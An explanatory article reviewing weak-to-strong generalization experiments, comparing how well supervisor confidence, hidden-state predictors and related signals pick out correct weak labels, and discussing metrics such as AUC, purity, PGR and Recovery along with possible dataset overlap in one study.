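# Which label-reliability estimates predicted correctness in weak-to-strong experiments

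## What does it mean for a reliability signal to work?

Weak-to-strong generalization is when a capable machine learning model trains on a less capable model's answers and becomes more accurate than that model, as often happens. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI set up the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Because that is hard to test directly, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the supervised system.

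The large model learns some of the small model's mistakes. In the basic version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues found that the two models often agreed on more test items than the small one answered correctly, which can only happen if the large model repeats some of the small model's errors. Much of the later work has therefore tried to identify the small model's wrong answers before training, without access to the correct ones, and to train the large model mainly on the rest.

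### The experiment

Burns and colleagues took datasets with known answers and split the training items into two parts. They fine-tuned (further trained) a small pretrained model, called the weak supervisor, on the true answers to one part. The weak supervisor then answered the items in the other part, and its answers became the weak labels.

Next they fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels, without using any true labels. Finally, they fine-tuned the same large model on true labels instead. Its accuracy on the test set is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision. Some students in later experiments have exceeded this ceiling.

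The original tasks were 22 language datasets converted to yes/no questions, a set of chess puzzles, and the comparisons between chatbot responses that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models (models that predict which response a person would prefer). For the yes/no questions, the weak label was a probability, so a student trained on "55% yes" learns something about the supervisor's uncertainty even if no labels are filtered out. For chess, the label was only the supervisor's most likely move.

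True labels appear all over this procedure: in training the supervisor, in the ceiling, in the final scoring. Burns and colleagues allow this for scientific purposes, while noting that nobody would have such labels for tasks beyond human judgment. The restriction that matters here is narrower. A reliability signal is a score that estimates whether a weak label is correct, and whoever computes it may not look at the true answer to that item. Six kinds of signal recur in the literature:

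- Supervisor confidence: the probability that the supervisor assigns to its own label, or the confidence it states when asked.
- Hidden states: a small extra network's estimate, from the supervisor's internal activations, of whether the label is correct.
- Answers across prompts: how widely the supervisor's answers scatter when the same question comes in several forms.
- Agreement among supervisors: whether separate weak models give the same label.
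- The student's own beliefs: what the stronger model predicts for the item, whatever the weak label is.
- Preference margins: the gap between the supervisor's scores for the preferred and the rejected response.

A weak model's errors are harder to find than random errors would be. Burns and colleagues point out that these errors depend on the item, so they cluster where the model lacks some ability. A reliability signal from the same weak model may well fail on the same items.

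### Ranking, purity and the student's accuracy

Papers often call a signal "effective" based on quite different kinds of results. An invented example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a supervisor produces 1,000 weak labels, of which 700 are correct. A filter keeps the 500 labels with the highest scores, and 425 of those are correct.

One test of a reliability signal is whether it ranks correct labels above wrong ones. This is usually measured by the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The example contains 700 × 300 = 210,000 pairs of one correct and one wrong label. The filter kept the correct label and dropped the wrong one in 95,625 pairs, and did the reverse in 20,625. In the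 remaining 93,750, it kept both or dropped both. If the signal were only "keep" or "drop", those remaining pairs would all be ties and the AUC would be 0.68. With a finer score, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.90, depending on the order within the kept and dropped groups, so a good result at one cut-off is weak evidence about the ranking as a whole.

The AUC also differs from calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches how often the labels are correct. If 70% of the 1,000 labels are correct and every label gets a confidence of 70%, calibration is perfect, but the AUC is 0.5 and a filter can't use the confidences to tell correct labels from wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), which compares language models' confidence in English and African languages, makes the same point with a model that reports 30% on every item. Conversely, a signal that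 gives every correct label 99% and every wrong one 98% ranks the labels perfectly but is badly calibrated.

A filter that keeps a fixed number of top-scoring labels depends only on the order of the scores. As *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* notes, any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, so recalibration in that form cannot improve such a filter. Calibration matters when a filter keeps every label scored above 90% and that figure is meant to be the probability that a label is correct. The scale of the scores also matters in loss reweighting, which keeps every label in the training set but gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

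Purity is the share of correct labels among those a filter keeps. In the example, the filter raises purity from 70% to 85% and removes 225 of the 300 errors. It also removes 275 correct labels, which is more than the number of errors it removes and nearly two fifths of all the correct labels.

This holds beyond the made-up numbers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) considers a language model that withholds its least confident answers. Even with a well-calibrated confidence signal, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding more than half of the valid answers. The paper puts typical published AUCs for factual question answering at 0.70 to 0.85, and finds that the loss of valid answers becomes negligible only at an AUC of about 0.95. The paper is about what a model should tell users rather than what a student should train on, but the trade-off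 is the same.

Purity also depends on factors other than the quality of the signal, including how strict the filter is and how often the supervisor was right to begin with. A stricter filter that kept 100 labels from the example, 95 of them correct, would have a purity of 95% but discard 605 correct labels. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.78 and a purity of 92% for one supervisor on SciQ, a set of science questions. For another supervisor on the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH, it reports a higher AUC of 0.83 but a purity of only 69%, presumably because that supervisor was right far less often.

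The ultimate goal is a better student, which neither a high AUC nor high purity guarantees. Many scattered errors may do the student little harm even if they are left in. The 275 lost labels may include most of the hard items, which could be the ones the student had most to learn from. Smaller training sets are also generally worse, all else being equal.

A fair comparison therefore fixes the retention budget, the number of weak labels a filter may keep. In the example, the student trained on the filtered 500 should be compared with a student trained on 500 weak labels drawn at random, about 350 of them correct. This isolates the value of the selection. Comparing it with a student trained on all 1,000 labels tests whether filtering is worth doing at all, and a filter can easily beat the random 500 but do worse than the full 1,000. Loss reweighting discards nothing, so purity does not apply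 to it and the full set is its natural baseline.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues hold the budget equal in this way. On multiple-choice questions, they set it to the number of weak labels that are correct, up to a cap of 2,000. In the invented example that would be 700, the largest budget at which a perfect filter could reach 100% purity. They need the true labels to calculate this number, but not to decide which items to keep. Someone without true labels would have to guess the budget or estimate it from a small labelled sample, so results at this budget may somewhat overstate how well filtering would work in practice.

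### Two ratios for the student's score

Raw accuracies are hard to compare across tasks, so most papers convert them into a ratio. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (strong ceiling − supervisor)

All three accuracies come from the same test. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling scores 1. The measure works well in their ImageNet experiment, which tests image classification. The supervisor, an old image model named AlexNet, reached 56.6%, the student 64.2% and the ceiling 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of 41.5%.

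Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a ratio that looks almost the same, which they call Recovery:

Recovery = (student − untrained student) / (strong ceiling − untrained student)

Here zero means that training on the weak labels changed nothing. The ceiling also differs slightly, because it comes from true labels at the same retention budget rather than from the full set.

The choice of zero point can greatly change the result. In the multiple-choice part of their comparison, a supervisor with 43.1% accuracy labelled questions for OLMo2-13B, an open language model with 13 billion parameters. OLMo2-13B scored 73.8% before any training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered weak labels, and 81.2% after training on true labels. Recovery, measured from the untrained model's score, is 0.9 points out of 7.4, or 12%. PGR, measured from the supervisor's score, is 31.6 points out of 38.1, or 83%. The untrained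 model would already have had a PGR of 81%, so nearly all of the 83% was present before training on weak labels.

There is also no rule of thumb for converting between Recovery and PGR. The table shows three students from the same comparison. Of the two measures, Uzunoğlu and colleagues report only Recovery, so the PGR column is calculated from their accuracies. All figures are percentages.

| Student and task | Supervisor | Untrained student | Trained student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
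|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, multiple choice | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 12.2 |
| OLMo2-13B, chess puzzles | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 54.5 | 37.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama3.1-8B, mathematics | 43.5 | 45.8 | 44.2 | 51.7 | 8.8 | −25.5 |

In chess the order is reversed, and Recovery is higher than PGR. The untrained models scored zero in this evaluation, where base models often failed to write a valid move, so Recovery includes the student's gain from learning the format. As long as a student stays below the ceiling, the ratio with the lower starting point is higher. In the mathematics row, PGR is positive and Recovery is negative. The student ended up slightly better than its supervisor but worse than it had been before training, so it would have been better to use the untrained model.

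Burns and colleagues saw the same thing in chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors were less accurate than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR does not show this, because it measures whether the student outperformed its supervisor. Whether the weak labels helped the student is usually more relevant for judging a reliability signal.

Another possible baseline is the large model trained on the same small set of true labels used to train the supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), a theoretical paper, compares the student's error with that model's. If the student's error is higher, the weak labels were not worth generating, regardless of the student's PGR.

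### When the gap is too small to divide by

PGR has another weakness, which comes from its denominator. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, used it with the language model Mistral-7B supervising Llama3-8B. The supervisor's accuracy was 0.116 and the ceiling 0.126. The student that trained on unfiltered labels reached 0.092, so its PGR is

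(0.092 − 0.116) / (0.126 − 0.116) = −0.024 / 0.010 = −2.4

The supervisor and the ceiling are only one percentage point of accuracy apart here, so a disappointing fall of 2.4 points becomes a PGR of −2.4, which looks catastrophic and would dominate any average that included it. One point is about 13 of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. The standard error on an accuracy near 12% is about 0.9 points, so the gap in PGR's denominator is barely distinguishable from noise.

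PGR is meaningless when the supervisor beats the ceiling. This happened with the same pair of models on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, where the supervisor scored 0.894 and the ceiling scored 0.891. The unfiltered student scored 0.866, worse than both, but the formula would give it a PGR of about +9. Guo and Yang rightly treat PGR as invalid in such cases and leave the table cells empty.

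Values above 1 are less of a problem, since a student can beat the ceiling, but a narrow gap between supervisor and ceiling inflates them as well. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a supervisor at 11.4%, a ceiling at 19.6% and a student at 21.2%. The student's PGR is 119.5%, although it beats the ceiling by only 1.6 points.

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), which uses PGR to study misuse, computes it only on tasks where the strong model beats the weak one by at least four standard errors. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose their two models partly because of the substantial gap between them. Many of the experiments on reliability signals took neither of these sensible precautions. For those experiments, the difference in accuracy between the filtered student and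 its equal-budget baseline is a safer guide than the PGR.

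## Did keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels help?

Confidence is the easiest reliability signal to obtain, because the supervisor produces a probability with each label. Burns and colleagues tried filtering by confidence in 2023. It was one of about ten ideas in an appendix, most of which did not consistently improve on ordinary fine-tuning. They kept only the most confident 5% to 20% of labels in each class of answer. Taking the same share from each class stops the filter from keeping mostly "no" answers when the supervisor is more confident in those.

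Filtering helped only when the weak labels were very bad, around 60% correct, and stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% correct. The pattern was the same in language tasks and in chess. The supervisors' probabilities typically matched how often they were right, so poor calibration wasn't the reason. Burns and colleagues give no accuracies for individual runs and say they did not tune these methods optimally, so the thresholds are rough.

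### What a strict filter gives up

Filtering by a good confidence score can still produce a worse student, as a hypothetical calculation illustrates. In a yes/no task where the supervisor's errors fall at random, each wrong label cancels out a correct one, so if a fraction p of the labels is correct, the average label contributes a net signal of 2p − 1. The random scatter in that average shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. As a rule of thumb, n labels therefore provide about as much signal as n(2p − 1)² correct ones.

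Suppose the supervisor has labelled 10,000 items and a filter keeps the 2,000 most confident labels. The purities in the table are invented but possible for a calibrated supervisor.

| Correct among all 10,000 | Worth in correct labels | Correct among the 2,000 kept | Worth in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 80% | 720 |
| 70% | 1,600 | 92% | 1,411 |
| 80% | 3,600 | 98% | 1,843 |

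Filtering does much better than using the full set when the supervisor is right 60% of the time, slightly worse at 70% and much worse at 80%. At 80%, even a perfect filter would do worse, because its 2,000 correct labels count as only 2,000, which is less than the full set counts for. Under this rule, no filter that keeps a fifth of the labels can beat the full set once the supervisor is right more than about 72% of the time. For a filter that keeps only 5%, the limit is about 61%. These limits are close to what OpenAI found, although the rule doesn't apply directly to chess, where there are many possible answers.

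The table's assumption that errors are random matters a great deal. In a side experiment on science questions, Burns and colleagues compared two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy. They made one set by flipping labels at random, and the student trained on it became much more accurate than its labels. The errors in the other set came from a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce them exactly, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. Extra data does not average out such errors, so removing them helps more than the table implies. On the other hand, the table treats all items as equally instructive, and the items a weak model is sure about tend to be easy.

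Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, measured a similar tradeoff with real models. A small model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied weak labels for Llama-3 8B on yes/no versions of common language tasks. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for a true label and $0.10 for a weak one, then looked for the best way to spend a fixed budget. With up to $64, it was best to buy only weak labels, so 640 weak labels were more useful than 64 true ones. A mixture did best between $64 and roughly $1,000, and above that it was best to buy only true labels.

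So cutting the data tenfold to get clean labels helps only if enough labels remain for the student to learn the task. The trade-off is worse for a confidence filter, because some of the labels it keeps are wrong. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* filtered mathematics answers by how often the supervisor repeated them. As the threshold became stricter, the remaining labels kept getting cleaner, but the student first improved and then got worse.

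### A comparison at equal budgets

OpenAI compared its filters with ordinary fine-tuning on the weak labels. In 2026, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the same training recipe within each domain and kept the same number of labels with or without a filter, so even their "unfiltered" student trained on only a sample of the labels. A filter can beat that student more easily than one trained on all the labels. In the invented example with 80% correct labels, the 2,000 confident labels are equivalent to 1,843 correct ones, while 2,000 random labels are equivalent to only 720.

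The comparison covered three domains:

- Multiple choice: five sets of science and commonsense questions. OLMo2-1B supervised students from its own family with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B, from another family of open models, supervised students with 0.6 to 14 billion. The smallest student in each family was the same model as the supervisor.
- Chess: the same eight pairs of models on puzzles from the website Lichess, with a fixed budget of 50,000 labels. The supervisors first trained briefly on 10,000 puzzles with true answers, so that they could write valid moves.
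- Mathematics: Qwen3 models labelled the olympiad problems of Omni-MATH. Students with 4 or 8 billion parameters then trained on about 400 to 560 of those labels by reinforcement learning and took problems from AIME, an American competition, as their test.

The multiple-choice budget was the true number of correct weak labels, up to 2,000. Below that cap, the share of labels kept equals the supervisor's accuracy, so if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, 60% of its labels are kept. Any two selections of that size overlap heavily, which leaves a filter much less room to help or harm than when OpenAI kept only 5% or 20% of labels.

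Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested three confidence scores. The first was the log-probability that the supervisor gave its own answer, adjusted for the answer's length. The second was the same quantity computed with five worked examples in the prompt, and they tried it only on multiple-choice questions. For chess and mathematics, they also tested a third score, the confidence the supervisor stated when asked.

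The table shows each student's accuracy gain, in percentage points, over the same student trained on unfiltered labels. The "true labels" columns show the gain from correct labels at the same budget.

| Student | Multiple choice: log-probability | Multiple choice: with five examples | Multiple choice: true labels | Chess: log-probability | Chess: self-reported | Chess: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
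| OLMo2-1B | +0.2 | +1.0 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +0.5 | +3.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | −0.1 | +2.7 | +4.5 | +2.9 | +0.7 | +15.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | +0.4 | +3.2 | +6.5 | +2.4 | +0.4 | +16.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | +0.2 | +2.6 | +2.7 | +0.9 | −3.3 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +0.9 | −4.2 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.3 | +0.9 | +2.1 | +9.9 | +4.8 | +9.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +2.6 | −1.9 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.6 | −4.7 | +1.8 |

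#### Multiple choice

Filtering labels by plain log-probability made almost no difference on multiple choice, raising or lowering the averages by at most 0.4 points. Some students had little room to improve, but true labels would have added 6.5 points for OLMo2-13B. The supervisors averaged only 43.1% and 52.6% on these tests, so a confidence filter does not necessarily help even when many labels are wrong.

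Adding five worked examples to the prompt changed the result, and all eight students improved, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. One plausible reason is that a small pretrained model's probabilities partly reflect how familiar it is with the question format, and the examples reduce that effect.

Most of the largest gain came from one dataset, OpenBookQA. Training on unfiltered labels there lowered OLMo2-13B's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while training with the five-example filter raised it to 67.2%. Across the other four datasets, the same filter added only about 0.7 points on average. According to the paper, only this method was evaluated with examples in the prompt, but it is unclear whether that includes the student's final test or just the supervisor's scoring. If the student also saw the examples, some of the gain may come from them rather than from the choice of labels.

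#### Chess

Log-probability did better in chess, where it helped in seven of eight settings. The gain was usually between 1 and 3 points. Qwen3-4B was an outlier, gaining 9.9 points, but its unfiltered run may have gone badly. That student reached only 74% of the accuracy that true labels gave it, compared with 91% to 96% for the students with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The supervisors were very weak, solving only 28.5% (OLMo2) and 6.9% (Qwen3) of the test puzzles. OpenAI's result suggests that filtering should help with supervisors roughly this weak. But very bad labels did surprisingly little harm to some students. If Qwen3-0.6B was about as accurate on the training pool as on the test, about 93% of its unfiltered labels were wrong. Qwen3-14B still solved 38.1% of the test puzzles after training on those labels, compared with 39.9% after training on true labels.

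The equal-budget comparison shows that confidence selected a better 50,000 labels than chance did, but it doesn't show whether those 50,000 would have beaten the whole pool. The hidden-state predictor in the same comparison kept 50,000 of Qwen3-0.6B's labels, about 95% of them correct. Since Qwen3-0.6B is right 6.9% of the time, the full pool must have held something like 700,000 labels.

Self-reported confidence was much less reliable. Filtering by it added less than a point for the OLMo2 students and hurt four of the five Qwen3 students, by 1.9 to 4.7 points. If the stated confidence had been unrelated to label quality, the filter would have chosen labels effectively at random, and the students should have scored about the same. The losses suggest that it tended to select worse labels or less useful puzzles. Chance in the choice of test puzzles is unlikely to explain them, because the test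 was large enough to make a 0.9-point gap between two other students significant (p = 0.007). Differences between training runs could still account for some of the loss.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues report AUC and purity for their hidden-state predictor but not for the confidence filters, so we can't tell whether log-probability failed on multiple choice because it ranked the labels badly, or because it ranked them well and the cleaner labels didn't help. The hidden-state predictor beat plain log-probability in most of these settings, which shows that better selections existed.

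#### Mathematics

Neither score consistently helped the Qwen3 students in mathematics. Filtering by log-probability changed the result by +1.1, −0.4, −0.5 and +0.5 points in the four pairings of supervisor and student. Filtering by self-reported confidence lowered it by less than a point in all four.

The baseline was unusually strong here. The experimenters divided the problems by difficulty and drew more from the groups in which the supervisor was more accurate, which requires knowing the true answers. The "unfiltered" labels were therefore probably cleaner than a random sample would have been, and the comparison somewhat understates what the filters achieved.

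Qwen models are also a poor test of label quality in mathematics, because earlier work had found that reinforcement learning can improve them even when the rewards are spurious. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore ran a further test with Google's Gemma3-1B as the supervisor and Llama3.1-8B, which is less prone to this, as the student. Each filter chose 500 of about 7,500 training problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores on 500 test problems were:

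| Training of Llama3.1-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 45.8% |
| Unfiltered weak labels | 43.0% |
| Highest log-probability | 41.3% |
| Highest self-reported confidence | 44.2% |
| True labels | 51.7% |

Both filters left the student worse than it had been before training. Self-reported confidence did better than log-probability, the reverse of the chess result, but with so few test problems a difference of one to three points could be chance. The student had room to improve, since training on 500 true labels added 6 points. Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest that probabilities are miscalibrated on long chains of reasoning. A fluent solution can have a high probability at each word and still reach the wrong answer.

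### The EleutherAI replication

Scherlis, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated OpenAI's language experiments with open models in *Experiments in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). Qwen1.5 0.5B supervised Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets. Four were uninformative because all the models were nearly perfect on them, and the student outperformed its supervisor on the other 21. The researchers did not filter labels by the supervisor's own confidence, so they did not test OpenAI's thresholds of 60% and 70% to 80%. They did test several methods based on the student's confidence.

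The most promising was the auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues had introduced. It keeps every weak label but adds a term that rewards the student for holding to its own confident predictions:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's own yes/no answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target, and α sets how much the student's own answer counts. EleutherAI set α to 0.5. The method beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but one-sided tests gave p = 0.135 (a paired t-test on the size of the differences) and p = 0.079 (a rank-based test). Sixteen or more wins out of 21 would happen by chance only about once in 75 tries, so the high p-values imply that some of the five losses were large.

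Mallen and Belrose, who also worked on the replication, tried the same loss in their study of labelling budgets. Students trained with it scored a point lower than those trained ordinarily at four of five budgets and the same at the fifth, but the differences were within the margin of error. OpenAI had reported large benefits mainly for much bigger students, so these results do not contradict the original finding.

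Another method did the opposite of confidence filtering. It trained the student only on items the student was still unsure about, on the view that the student had little left to learn from the rest. This was not convincingly better than ordinary training. EleutherAI also fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and dropped the 10% of labels they disagreed with most, which gave poor results compared with using all the labels. These filters removed a far smaller share of the labels than OpenAI's did, so lost data can't fully explain the poor results, and the filters may have removed the wrong labels.

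### When calibrated confidence fails

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives theoretical upper and lower bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor needs to be both accurate and well calibrated. But this result applies to learning from the supervisor's labels in general, and it doesn't imply that the student benefits from discarding the uncertain ones.

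One reason is that the weak labels in OpenAI's yes/no tasks were probabilities, which already indicated how doubtful each label was. For a student that starts out undecided at 50%, a label's initial cross-entropy gradient is proportional to the label's distance from 50%, so a label of "55% yes" has only a ninth of the initial influence of one of "95% yes". Deleting doubtful labels therefore mostly just shrinks the training set. This can't explain the chess result, since those labels carried no probabilities.

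A confidence filter also keeps the wrong labels that the supervisor gave high confidence. Even if confidence is perfectly calibrated, one in twenty labels with 95% confidence is wrong. These errors may well be systematic, for example because the weak model always follows a misleading pattern, and a student can learn to copy systematic errors. A stricter threshold leaves fewer of them but also removes correct labels that could have outweighed them.

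There are too few experiments to support a general rule, but the successes have something in common.

 

Confidence filtering worked best in chess, where the labels were very inaccurate, the pool was large enough to leave 50,000 labels after filtering, and the supervisor had been trained on correct answers before rating its own confidence. On multiple-choice questions, filtering did little or nothing for supervisors without such training unless they were given worked examples. When the supervisor is already right three times out of four, or labels are scarce, strict filtering is more likely to hurt the student than help it.

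Researchers can also use confidence to choose which labels the student trains on first, instead of which to discard. Wen and colleagues hand-tuned earlier methods, including training on confident weak labels, and none exceeded a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences. One of their AI research agents instead trained the student for two passes on the more confident half of the labels, then for three passes on the full set at half the learning rate, and reached a PGR of 0.68 on the same task. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which probably inflates that figure, and nobody has isolated how much of the gain came from the ordering.

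## Do the supervisor's hidden states reveal more than its stated confidence?

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model computes its output from the final layer's hidden states. Each hidden state in Qwen3-0.6B contains 1,024 numbers, so it could hold information about whether an answer is right that the answer's probability does not.

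Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a neural trust function, to extract this information. In their equal-budget comparison, it was the best filter in most settings, though overlapping datasets probably explain part of its success on multiple-choice questions.

### How a neural trust function works

1. The supervisor answers questions from a source dataset whose true answers are known. For each answer, the experimenters save the last-layer hidden state at the final token and record whether the answer was right.
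2. They train a small network to predict from the hidden state alone whether the answer was right. Its output is a score between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the answer is correct.
3. The supervisor labels the target pool, for which no true answers are available, and the network scores each weak label from its hidden state.
4. The student trains on the n labels with the highest scores.

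The hidden state at the final token can carry information from the whole question and answer, so one token may be enough. Scoring takes little extra compute because the supervisor already generates its hidden states when it produces the labels.

For multiple choice, the source dataset was MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and the targets were the five science and commonsense sets. For mathematics, the Qwen3 predictors were trained on MATH and scored answers to harder problems from Omni-MATH. The chess predictors were trained on one sample of Lichess puzzles and applied to a separate sample from the same dataset, so chess does not test transfer to a new dataset.

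| Labels scored | Supervisor | AUC | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, average of five sets | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 98% |
| Multiple choice, average of five sets | OLMo2-1B | 0.89 | 93% |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 69% |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-4B | 0.81 | 68% |
| Omni-MATH | Qwen3-8B | 0.81 | 73% |
| MATH | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | 0.93 | 93% |

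The paper describes the Gemma3-1B predictor inconsistently. An appendix describes it as trained on GSM8K and applied to MATH, while the full results table lists it as trained on MATH and applied to Omni-MATH. The appendix's description is more plausible, since 95% purity would be remarkable for a one-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH's olympiad problems.

### Where the signal lies

Uzunoğlu and colleagues varied the design on chess puzzles, with Qwen3-0.6B as the supervisor. Their standard version used the last of 28 layers, the final answer token and 50,000 labelled puzzles. Every other row in the table changes one of these choices. The AUCs come from 1,000 held-out puzzles in a separate split of the data, so they differ somewhat from the main results.

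| Version | AUC |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.96 |
| Layer 1 | 0.77 |
| Layer 5 | 0.89 |
| Layer 13 | 0.93 |
| Last token of the question | 0.74 |
| Average over all answer tokens | 0.77 |
| 10,000 labelled puzzles | 0.89 |
| 1,000 labelled puzzles | 0.84 |
| 100 labelled puzzles | 0.76 |

The signal is strongest late in the network and at the end of the answer. In another test, compressing the hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 16 gave an AUC of 0.87, and compressing it to 256 gave 0.93, slightly better than the full state's 0.91.

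The AUC was 0.74 at the last token of the question, before the supervisor had written its move. Hidden states at that point may partly reflect the move it is about to make, but a predictor could also do well just by recognising which puzzles are hard for the supervisor. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates these possibilities in models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the models' reasoning, hidden states added little to comparisons across questions once the baseline included question difficulty. They still helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, where difficulty can't explain the result.

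A filter for weak labels compares answers to different questions, so it can reach high purity partly by selecting easy questions. Its AUC does not show how much of its success comes from doing so.

### Did the multiple-choice predictor transfer?

The multiple-choice average of 0.92 conceals two very different groups of datasets.

| Dataset | OLMo2-1B: AUC | OLMo2-1B: purity | Qwen3-0.6B: AUC | Qwen3-0.6B: purity |
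|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 98.1% | 0.998 | 99.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 99.0% | 0.997 | 99.6% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 100.0% | 1.000 | 100.0% |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 92.0% | 0.851 | 98.0% |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 75.5% | 0.761 | 90.5% |

A perfect ranking of a weak model's answers on an unfamiliar dataset would be very surprising. The subject matter doesn't explain it, because SciQ, ARC and OpenBookQA all consist of science questions.

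The likely explanation is that the predictor had already trained on many of the same questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report about 100,000 labelled examples in the MMLU training data. But MMLU itself has only 15,908 questions, nearly all of them for testing (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The rest must come from the auxiliary training set that accompanies MMLU, which contains data from ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a reading-comprehension test (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023, *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*). *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) also describes MMLU's training data as focused on reading comprehension, unlike its test questions.

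The predictor scored weak labels for the training questions of ARC and OpenBookQA, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues do not mention removing duplicates. If the duplicates remained, the predictor had learned from the true answers to much of its supposedly unlabelled pool.

This would also explain why predictors trained on each target dataset's own labels had a surprisingly lower average AUC (0.82) than the predictor trained on MMLU (0.92). Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to MMLU's size, and more data may help. But size alone doesn't explain why the MMLU predictor was almost perfect on three datasets and much worse on the other two.

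SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the better test of transfer. The AUCs on these datasets were 0.69 to 0.85, well above chance, and the selected labels were correct much more often than the supervisors' test answers. For example, Qwen3-0.6B answered only 43.6% of SocialIQA's test questions correctly, but 90.5% of its selected labels were right.

The predictors almost completely failed to transfer to a different kind of task. One trained on chess had an AUC of only 0.556 on multiple-choice questions. Training a general predictor on about a million examples of whether the supervisor had guessed the next token of a text correctly also gave unreliable results. The signal seems to depend on the format of the task, so a predictor needs labelled examples in a similar format.

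### Did the students improve?

The next table shows the students' accuracy on multiple choice and chess, in percent.

| Student | Multiple choice: unfiltered | Multiple choice: hidden-state filter | Multiple choice: true labels | Chess: unfiltered | Chess: hidden-state filter | Chess: true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 49.0 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 37.7 |
| OLMo2-7B | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
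| OLMo2-13B | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.2 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 10.6 | 15.5 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 22.1 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 | 27.0 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 | 33.7 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

The filter beat unfiltered labels in all 16 cases, and on multiple choice it always came within 0.6 points of true labels. That isn't surprising for ARC and OpenBookQA, where almost all the labels the filter kept were correct. The averages below, calculated from the accuracies of all eight students, show the gain over unfiltered labels in percentage points, separately for those two datasets and the other two.

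| Selection | ARC and OpenBookQA | SciQ and SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Log-probability with five examples | +1.9 | +1.0 |
| Reward model | +0.6 | −2.4 |
| Hidden states | +3.2 | +1.3 |
| True labels | +3.2 | +1.4 |

The filter still did well on SciQ and SocialIQA, where overlap is less of a concern. It improved every student on both datasets, and true labels were barely better. But its lead over log-probability with five worked examples shrinks from 1.3 points to 0.2. That confidence score needs only those five examples, although they may also have helped the student directly.

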